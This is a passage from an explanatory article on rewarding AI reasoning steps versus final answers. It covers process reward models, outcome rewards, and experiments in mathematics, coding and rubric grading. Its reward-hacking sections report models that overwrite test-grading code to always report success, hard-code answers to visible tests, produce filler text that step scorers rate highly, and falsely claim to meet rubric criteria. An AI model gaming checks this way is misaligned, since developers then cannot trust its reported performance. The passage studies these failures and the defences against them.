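| Applying a technique after reaching the conclusion | Process | Record dated forecasts before and after |
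| Leaving out awkward evidence or subjects | Process | Let graders see the files and earlier drafts |
| Reviewing only unwelcome reports | Process | Draw reports at random and publish the marks for each standard |
| Wording forecasts vaguely | Outcome | Require a number, a deadline and a definite event |
| Choosing easy questions | Outcome | Assign questions and compare scores with the crowd's |
| Forecasting late | Outcome | Fill in missing days, and weight days by when accuracy matters |
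| Withholding information from rivals | Outcome, especially scores relative to the crowd | Score teams or reward rationales that help others |
| Influencing the event | Outcome | Exclude people with power over it |
| Exaggerating to win | Outcome, when only first place counts | Pay by score or use a lottery based on accuracy |

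## Training experiments that reward AI reasoning steps or final answers

AI developers can run experiments that intelligence agencies can't. They can give two copies of the same model the same problems, reward one for its steps and the other for its answers, and compare the results. Most of these experiments use mathematics, because a program can check the answers.

These experiments usually use reinforcement learning. A model tries each problem many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model so that it writes high-scoring text more often. Under process supervision, the person or program scores the steps in the reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes before its answer.

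### One solution scored two ways

Suppose the Kessel crossing has four lanes, each lane clears 15 trucks an hour, and one lane is shut. A model has to work out how many trucks get through in three hours. It writes:

1. 4 − 1 = 3 lanes are open.
2. 3 × 15 = 45 trucks an hour.
3. 45 × 3 = 125 trucks.

The right answer is 135. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, define the two rewards as

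process reward = correct steps / total steps

outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

The model earns a process reward of 2/3 and an outcome reward of 0. The outcome reward would also have been 0 if every line had been nonsense.

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) deliberately chose a bad example, in which a man uses six face masks a day and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", but it then multiplied six by two and got 12, so an outcome reward gives the solution full marks.

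A process reward depends on what counts as a correct step. Palandye and colleagues compared each step with a reference solution. A model could validly start with 4 × 15 = 60 trucks and then subtract the closed lane's 15, but its first step would not match the reference. Like a tradecraft checklist, this kind of reward can penalize good work that uses an unexpected method.

### Where the step labels come from

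Developers often lack a reference solution, so they train a second model, called a process reward model, to score the first model's steps. It learns from labeled steps, and the labels can come from people, sampled continuations or a checker.

Uesato and colleagues showed human annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. The annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, either a false statement or a move that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before it counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. The researchers threw out about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels.

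Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) collected about 800,000 labels for reasoning steps. They hired only people who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test problems. The labellers knew each problem's correct final answer. Knowing the outcome would invite outcome bias in grading intelligence reports, but in mathematics it mostly helps, because a wrong answer proves that at least one step is wrong. Labellers who see a right answer may still read the steps less carefully.

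Labeling steps by sampling continuations is cheaper than using human labelers. A program takes the solution up to a given step, has a model finish it many times, and counts how often the model gets the right answer. Suppose the model reaches the right answer, 135, in 14 of 16 attempts after step 2, but after step 3 in only the 2 of 16 where it happens to notice the error. Step 2 gets a label of 0.875 and step 3 gets 0.125. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) points out that these labels are percentages, whereas human labels are 0 or 1.

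These labels can mislead because they grade each step by outcome. A bad step gets a high label if the model usually recovers from it, and a good step gets a low one if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

A checker tests the step itself. For example, a simple program can reject 45 × 3 = 125 without using any information about the trucks in the problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this idea to solutions built from small software operations, each with a declaration of its inputs and outputs. A program checks every step against its declaration. This needs neither human labels nor a learned judge, but it can miss errors of meaning. Dividing 45 by 3 is the wrong step in the truck problem, but it can pass the check because it also returns a number.

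A process reward model trained on such labels estimates the probability that each new step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. If the three steps above got 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, the solution would score 0.09.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, to train a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their outcome-trained model learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and their process-trained model learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a separate scoring model.

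| Training | How they chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Scoring model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Scoring model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but fewer of the process-trained model's right answers came from faulty steps. The size of that difference is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. Under majority vote, the rates are 7.9% for outcome training and 4.8% for process training if a fault counts only when both raters saw it. If a fault counts when either rater saw it, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%.

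The two training methods being compared also differ in the amount of feedback, not just the kind. A human-written solution contains hundreds of words and symbols, while a final answer contains only a few, so outcome training needed very little feedback for the accuracy it achieved.

The scoring model in the table was trained only on final answers, yet its judgments of individual steps matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels used in its training just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used its scores as the reward instead of checking the answer directly, the outcome-trained model's rate of faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. In other work, a bad step can improve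 the measured result, as when a system raises its user ratings by manipulating people.

Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a harder collection of problems. They trained scoring models and measured only how often each one picked a correct solution from a large set; they didn't use rewards to train a model to solve problems. The process-trained scorer succeeded on 78.2% of 500 problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for majority vote. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the gap between the two scorers on MATH widened as they got more solutions to choose from.

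The two scorers had learned from different solutions, which could have caused the gap. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test in which every scorer learned from the same solutions, and the large process-trained scorer labelled them in place of humans. Scorers trained on process labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. This is the better comparison, though it relies on a labeller that was itself trained on process labels.

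One reason step labels help on hard problems may be that they carry more information than a grade on the final answer. In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model fails a problem 95% of the time, learning that it failed provides only 0.07 bits. Learning which of ten equally likely steps contained the first error provides another 3.3 bits.

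Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision led to more accurate final answers than outcome supervision, while Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference. Lightman and colleagues think scale explains the discrepancy. In their data, a little process feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and more process feedback did better. They had hoped process supervision would be safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, but this one improved it. They did not know whether the improvement would hold outside mathematics.

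### Why large-scale training turned to checked answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek went the other way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from two simple rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Programs checked both. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions, and the software compared each one with the rest of its group:

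advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all 16 solutions are correctly formatted but only 4 are right, each right solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software then makes everything in the right solutions more likely, including any bad steps.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for high school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also wrote longer reasoning traces and went back over its work more often, although the training did not directly reward either behavior.

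DeepSeek avoided using learned models to score either steps or final answers on reasoning problems, because its researchers had seen such models lead to reward hacking in long training runs and retraining them was expensive. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project, adds that the team had tried process reward models early on and dropped them because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The researchers also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

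R1-Zero shows that rewarding checked answers can be enough for large gains. It is weaker evidence that step rewards would have done worse, because DeepSeek gave them up early and partly for practical reasons. Training on checked answers also left R1-Zero with reasoning traces that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, in effect a small process reward, which made the traces more readable and the model slightly less accurate.

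A model also learns nothing from outcome rewards when all its attempts fail. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, each one's reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. *VeriGate* (2026) proposes using step scores from a process reward model only in such cases. It treats these models as too unreliable to provide the main reward because they are trained on imperfect labels.

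### Whether final answers contain enough information

A shopper who sees only the totals on many bills can work out the prices of bread and milk if the bills combine them in different ways. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a similar result about training.

In their model, a solution has H steps and each step has a true reward, but the developer sees only the total for each of n solutions. The developer considers a set of candidate rules for rewarding steps, R, and picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the totals. Let J be the true average reward that some new model would earn, and Ĵ the estimate from the chosen rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every new model,

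|Ĵ − J| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate rules. C measures how well the data cover what the new model does. To find it, take each possible step in each situation, divide how often the new model takes it by how often the old model took it, and keep the largest ratio.

The developer can then use the estimated step rewards in any method designed for process supervision. In this sense, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. But under this bound, a solution with twice as many steps can need eight times as much data for the same guarantee.

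The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The data are a fixed set of independent solutions from one model.
- The candidate rules include the true one.
- The total is the sum of the step rewards, and each of these depends only on the current situation and the step taken.
- The data cover the new model's steps well enough to keep C small.

The assumption about coverage is harder to meet with language models. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position. In a reasoning trace, the situation is everything written so far, so two traces that differ in one word can never reach the same situation afterward. Suppose a new model always makes a choice that the old one made half the time, for 20 steps in a row. C can be as low as 2 if different routes lead back to the same situations, but it is 2²⁰, or about a million, if they never do. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for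 text, covering the steps essentially means covering whole solutions.

They also leave open what happens when a model gathers new data as it learns, as R1-Zero did. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and found an efficient method for problems that are easy to cover. But they also built a two-step problem where the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of unknowns in the reward under outcome feedback, compared with roughly the square of that number under step feedback.

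The theorem also does not guarantee sound reasoning. The face mask solution earned full marks for its outcome despite the faulty step "2 days in a day", so a rule can fit outcomes perfectly without penalizing that error. Jia and colleagues' proof concerns earning reward, whereas the main benefit that Uesato and colleagues found was in the quality of the steps.

The paper's second theorem concerns rewards based on sampled continuations. A developer could reward each step by the chance of success after it, or by how much the step changed that chance. For step 3 of the truck problem, the chance is 0.125 and the change is 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.75. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding the change leads to the same best model as rewarding the outcome, while rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse one. This is likely because a model could keep collecting 0.875 by restating step 2 without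 getting closer to an answer.

### Step rewards for a small model

Palandye and colleagues tested both rewards, and mixtures of them, on a model with only half a billion parameters. Before training, the model answered without written reasoning and solved 33.13% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The researchers also examined the reasoning traces for 45 sampled questions.

| Weight on process / outcome | Correct answers | Valid traces |
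|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90 / 10 | 61.10% | 60% |
| 50 / 50 | 57.40% | Not reported |
| 10 / 90 | 49.30% | Not reported |
| 0 / 100 | 53.75% | 40% |

The gap of ten percentage points between pure process and pure outcome rewards amounts to about 130 questions, which is too many to explain by the choice of questions. Random variation in training could still have affected the gap, since the results don't include the spread across repeated runs. The missing spread is also a reason not to read much into the poor result for the 10/90 mixture, which Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals.

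The researchers write in their abstract that process rewards produced more valid steps, but their table shows the opposite for whole traces. A plausible cause is that the model earned credit for each step that matched the reference. Its traces differed from the reference solutions by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 under outcome rewards, even though the researchers penalized very long traces. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, the process-trained model imitated complete human solutions and made fewer faulty steps. Process feedback therefore doesn't guarantee better reasoning, and much depends on exactly what the developer rewards.

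The 90/10 mixture had the most valid traces and nearly the best accuracy. The hybrid group in the forecasting tournament similarly came close to the best on both accuracy and useful rationales.

Small models may gain more from step rewards because they fail more often. Palandye and colleagues sampled five attempts per question. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a question, all five attempts fail 59% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from an outcome reward. But they tested only one size of model, and they gave the process-trained model more information, since its reward drew on full reference solutions. Lightman and colleagues found that process labels helped both their largest scorers and ones built with about 200 times less computing power, so model size can't be the whole explanation.

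### Learning to find errors from final answers

A developer may be able to train a process reward model without any step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade solutions. Each grader writes out its reasoning, marks every step as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if not, regardless of how it marked the steps. After training on only 3,200 solutions, the graders were much better at finding the first faulty step.

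The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, on ProcessBench, which tests this skill. The easy problems come from GSM8K and the hard ones from OmniMath, a set of olympiad-level questions.

| Model | Source of its training labels | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampled continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
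| Qwen3-4B | No special training | 64.8 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sampled continuations | 81.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Final answers, with written reasoning | 84.6 | 69.0 | 77.7 |

Another version of Qwen3-4B, built for longer reasoning, improved from 60.3 to 85.2.

These results depend heavily on label quality. For the older model, human labels produced an average score nearly twice as high as labels from sampled continuations. Training the newer model on labels from sampled continuations helped with easy problems but made it worse at hard ones than it was without special training. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) similarly reports that existing process reward models often fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

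Writing out the reasoning also mattered. Fan and colleagues tried two older methods that learn from final answers without writing out any reasoning. With the same 3,200 solutions, these methods averaged only 28.6 and 26.7.

The gains were smaller on agent tasks, in which a model searches for information, uses software or deals with a customer over several turns. For these tasks, the researchers measured how often a grader found the first error. One version of Qwen3-4B improved from 42.5% to 45.0%, and the other from 43.7% to 49.1%. A larger model improved by 17 points on one set of tasks and got 3 points worse on another. These percentages and the F1 scores are on different scales, so the comparison between mathematics and agent tasks is only approximate.

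Fan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for it. They show that the grader's written reasoning must contain a minimum amount of information about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome beforehand − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the steps are known

Suppose the outcome starts as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the grader's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, which accounts for 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are right almost determines whether the answer is right, so the last term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least about 0.53 bits of information about the steps. In an agent task, a model can search poorly and still succeed, or act sensibly and fail because a website is down. If knowing which steps were right leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the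 outcome, the minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

Agent tasks also need different labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers models that look up documents as they reason, and scores each step both on its logic and on whether the retrieved passages support it. For example, a model might reason validly from the claim that Arvenian customs staff have orders to close the crossing, but someone still has to check whether the intercept contains such an order.

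Labels that stop at the first error suit newer models badly, since these often correct themselves. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a scorer that allows for this. It estimates the chance α that a step breaks sound reasoning and the chance β that it repairs an earlier error. If p is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

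p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

Suppose the truck solution has a p of 0.95 after step 2. The bad multiplication has an α of 0.9 and a β of 0.1, which lowers p to 0.10. If the model then writes "that should be 135", with an α of 0.02 and a β of 0.9, p rises to about 0.91. Multiplying the step probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues did, would leave the corrected solution with a low score.

Because every step affects the final p, outcome labels can also help train the scorer. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of OpenAI's human step labels and added outcome labels for many other solutions. When their scorer supplied the rewards for training, the resulting models did 2.1% better on average than models trained with an established process reward model. The gain is modest, but it suggests that a small set of careful step labels can be more useful when developers combine it with outcome labels, which are easier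 to collect.

### Training on graded proofs

Proofs are a harder case for outcome rewards because the last line is known in advance. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. It writes both numbers as 2a + 1, adds them to get 4a + 2, and concludes that the sum is even. The algebra and conclusion are correct, but using the same letter for both numbers means the proof covers only the case where they are equal. A program that checked only the last line would give full marks. Grading a proof's outcome reliably therefore requires grading its steps.

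Mathematicians can grade proofs, but their time is expensive. Another language model is cheaper, but may accept a persuasive mistake. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. The results for individual steps are used as labels to train a grader that reads proofs in ordinary language. The trained grader doesn't need a Lean version of the proof, so a developer could use its scores to reward a model that writes proofs in English.

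Lean checks steps more reliably than a model does, but it checks only the formal version of each step. If a translator turned the faulty proof into Lean and gave the two odd numbers different letters, Lean would accept a step that the original proof didn't justify. That result would train the grader to accept the mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by having mathematicians compare a random sample of the translations with the original proofs.

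## How AI models exploit each kind of reward

A grader that accepts faulty proofs does more damage in training than in an exam, because training makes a model write more of whatever the grader accepts. Producing such proofs is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted to encourage. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat, because a shortcut can score as well as real work.

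### Passing a test without solving the task

The clearest examples come from coding, where developers usually reward a model if its program passes a set of tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports giving OpenAI's o3 a programming-contest task. The model replaced the function that marked solutions with one that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program and got a perfect score. Across one set of tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs.

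A model can also exploit a test without touching the marking code. Suppose it has to write a program for the truck problem, and the only visible test is for three open lanes and three hours, where the answer is 135 trucks. A program that always prints 135 would pass that test but fail a hidden one with two lanes and four hours, where the answer is 120. *SpecBench* (2026) compares results on visible and hidden tests across 30 large coding tasks, and some agents had stored the answers to the visible tests in lookup tables. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), some leading coding models still exploit their tests, though they differ in how often and to what extent.

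### Right answers from unsound reasoning

In mathematics, a program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess as much credit as a careful derivation.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this matters. They had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on final answers, solve 146 olympiad problems. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read the reasoning and counted a solution as sound only if every step followed from the ones before.

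| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public collection | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

An answer check would have given these models 80%, but only 40% of the solutions had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. The zero for the International Mathematical Olympiad is based on only 13 cases, so the true rate could still be about 20%. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) reports a similar gap on problems shortlisted for the same competition.

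*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts unsound solutions into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and correctly gets 1/4. Another is the miracle step, in which a confused derivation suddenly arrives at the right result. The researchers suspected that the model had memorized some answers, so they made it answer without reasoning. The right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution. This is consistent with memorization but doesn't prove it.

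Stronger models also reached right answers through bad reasoning, but less often. The researchers picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers rested on unsound reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were chosen to elicit bad reasoning, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems.

How common unsound right answers are depends mostly on how hard the problems are for the model. Suppose it properly solves a share s of them and, when it fails, still lands on the right answer with probability g. The unsound share of its right answers is

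(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

If g is 10%, that share is about 1% for a model that properly solves 90% of the problems and 47% for one that solves 10%. This may be why *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports very few unsound right answers on 500 problems from MATH, which are much easier than olympiad questions.

Guo and colleagues examined only models that had already been through outcome training, so their results can't show that the training caused the bad reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two models before and after outcome training. They first taught the models to analyze chess positions by listing candidate moves, estimating the chance of winning with each, and choosing one. Then they rewarded the models only for the quality of the chosen move. The models found the best move in about 54% of positions,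 up from 21%, but they became less likely to choose the move they had rated highest. One model did so 98% of the time before this training and 31% afterward, while the other fell from 96% to 72%.

### How step scorers come to favor steps that look right

A process reward model learns from examples of good and bad steps, and it can pick up anything that separates them. Good steps also tend to be tidy, confident and well connected, so style alone predicts many of the labels. This does little harm when the scorer grades ordinary solutions, but training a model on the scores can amplify the scorer's mistakes, because training reinforces whatever scores highest. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are sound and score 0.8, 69% are plainly wrong and score 0.2, and 1% are polished nonsense that scores 0.95. The scorer would do well in a test, since it would nearly always rank sound solutions above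 unsound ones. But during training, the polished nonsense can grow from 1% of the output to most of it.

Graders do seem to have this weakness. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a language model grading without reference material gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many on average. In the 20 cases where its marks differed most from those of a grader with reference material, 80% of the proofs were well presented but had basic logical errors. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) showed two step scorers solutions without the questions. The average score fell by only 0.07 out of 1 for Qwen's scorer and 0.20 for Skywork's, although nobody can tell whether a solution is right without knowing the question.

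They then trained a small model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, using only step scores as the reward. With a Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the model never got more than 4% of the answers right. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which scored well because the Qwen scorer is designed to detect errors and that sentence contains none.

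Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork reward came from style by rewording the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain from training. The other 57% may not have come from better mathematics, since the model still got nearly all its training problems wrong.

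This was a harsh test, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hardly solve such problems, which left little good reasoning to reward. *VeriGate* includes a fairer test on problems from MATH. A model of the same size answered 39.8% of the test problems correctly after training on final answers, but only 14.2% after training on step scores. With 7 billion parameters, the figures were 61.7% and 61.0%, so the damage may be much smaller in larger models. A second scorer, not used in training, helped reveal the problem. On a set of hard problems, it gave the small model's solutions an average of 0.03, while the scorer used in training gave them 0.51.

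Other experiments had similar results. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes models that drifted toward empty or nonsensical answers that earned high step scores. When the researchers changed how they trained the scorer, the models instead packed each solution into a single long step. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's process reward kept rising after its success rate had peaked and begun to fall. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning trace looks can make the trace a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

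### Rubrics that reward longer, worse answers

Many tasks have no single answer to check, so developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model decide which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A rubric for a report on the Kessel crossing might give 3 points for citing the order to customs staff, 2 for considering road repairs and 1 for including a map. A report that meets the first two criteria earns 5/6, or 0.83. It could earn the last point with a map of the wrong crossing if the grader checks only that there is a map.

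Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. They trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading models recheck the marks. Among the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, the share that all three checkers rejected rose during training with the weak grader, from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Many of the errors were simple, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

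The strong grader didn't fix the gaps in the rubric. The three checkers preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics may have caused this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should mention.

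Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of their training only once, and all their judges were language models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) somewhat eases the concern about single runs. In medical consultations, rubric training raised coverage of the expected content by 5 points and lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28, and every repeated run showed the same pattern.

Some models also learn to claim that their answers meet the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that scores fell when the researchers told a grader not to give credit for such claims alone. By one stage of training, all eight answers to a question had full marks 41.2% of the time, and in those cases the rubric could not steer the model toward better answers.

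### Judges that choose correctly for bad reasons

Developers also use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and turn those choices into rewards. A judge that guesses will be right half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence of good judgment.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore checked judges' reasons as well. They split human experts' explanations into separate points and counted how many of these each judge also made. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the answer the experts preferred. o3 made three of the experts' four points, including that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini made none. It praised the use of emoji and, without counting, took a heading that read "Under 100 Characters"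 as evidence that the limit was met.

Even the best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40% of the experts' points. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, because a judge can have a good reason that the experts didn't mention. More worryingly, when Wang and colleagues trained a judge by rewarding it only for correct choices, its match with the experts fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that behaves well in order to hide other aims, but their experiments show only that the judge's reasons were poor.

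Their repair was to multiply the two scores:

reward = score for reasons × score for the choice

The judge receives the score for its reasons only if it chooses correctly, so a score of 0.75 becomes 0.75 for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. A correct choice with worthless reasons also gets nothing. This reward raised the match with the experts to 37% and nearly eliminated one-sided praise. Average accuracy on two sets of difficult comparisons rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for the smaller judge and from 80.3% to 84.6% for the larger. On creative writing judged by a different group of people, the match rose only from 24% to 25%. Rewarding reasons alone failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

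### Putting the answer check first

For problems with a definite answer, developers can use the answer check to decide when to use the step scorer. *VeriGate* uses the scorer only when every attempt at a problem fails the check. It also judges each step partly by the steps that follow it and compares the result with the average for that problem, so a style that raises every score equally brings no advantage. The table shows test accuracy for the small model.

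| Reward | GSM8K | MATH | AMC | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% | 24.8% |
| Step scorer only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| Step scorer, but only when every attempt fails | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| Full VeriGate method | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

The gate prevented nearly all of the damage. Compared with answer checks alone, it raised scores by 3.0 percentage points for the small model and 1.6 for the larger one. The paper's headline gains of 20% and 12% look much larger because they are averages of relative improvements. About two-thirds of the small model's gain comes from one competition test, AMC. An improved version of answer-only training averaged 26.6% on the same six tests. The gate is a good safeguard for anyone who wants to use step scores, but only a modest reason to start using them.

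### Retraining the scorer and rewriting the rubric

A developer can also retrain the scorer on the model's latest attempts, so that tricks that fooled the old scorer become examples of bad steps for the new one. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* describes three rounds of this, each with a new scorer and each lasting until the agent's success rate leveled off. Success rose over the rounds, although some of the improvement may have come from the extra training. Developers have to keep retraining the scorer as the model changes, and the resources this takes were one reason DeepSeek avoided learned scorers.

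Better rubrics can help too. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each mathematics problem, with criteria aimed at known faults such as unjustified jumps. They trained a grader to apply the rubrics and used its scores as the reward. Compared with training on final answers, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. The chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at a competition problem reached the right answer through sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote out more steps. Gemini also judged the final results, but human checks found no sign that it favored the rubric-trained model.

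These rubrics probably worked better than the medical ones because they penalized specific errors instead of mostly rewarding extra content. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality fell while the total rubric score rose. They compared answers against each other on each aspect separately, so that a gain in one was less likely to hide a loss in another, and reported steadier improvement.

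### Checking claims with a program

The most direct fix is to replace the learned scorer with a program that checks each step against the right answer. Kim and colleagues trained their models to state intermediate claims in a fixed format so that simple programs could extract and check them, using a chess engine for positions and arithmetic for word problems. The table shows their results for a small model on GSM8K.

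| Training | Right answers | Correct arithmetic in the steps | Answer agrees with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then rewards for final answers | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then rewards for final answers and checked claims | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

The checks did not reduce accuracy, and they reversed most of the damage from outcome training. In chess, both models again chose the move they had rated highest about 98% of the time. They improved less at predicting how the game would continue, which requires looking many moves ahead. The method also depends on claims that a program can find and test, and few analytic reports consist of such claims.

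Formal proof languages such as Lean can check a wider range of mathematical steps, but only after someone has written a formal proof of each one. *ProofGap* (2026) tested whether five general-purpose models could write such proofs for steps taken from ordinary written solutions. With eight attempts per step, every model proved at least 97% of the shortest steps. On the longest, success ranged from 11% for GLM-5.2 to 66% for Claude Opus 4.8. A model's failure to prove a long step formally is therefore weak evidence that the step is wrong, and a reward that required formal proofs would penalize a lot of sound reasoning.

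## AI systems that forecast and write analytic reports

There is no equivalent of a chess engine for checking most claims in an analytic report, but events eventually show whether the report's forecasts were right. Developers can therefore train a model on questions about the world much as they train it on mathematics, grading its forecasts with a Brier score instead of an answer key. Such a model does the same work as a human analyst, so both process grading and outcome grading apply to it.

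### Training a model on resolved questions

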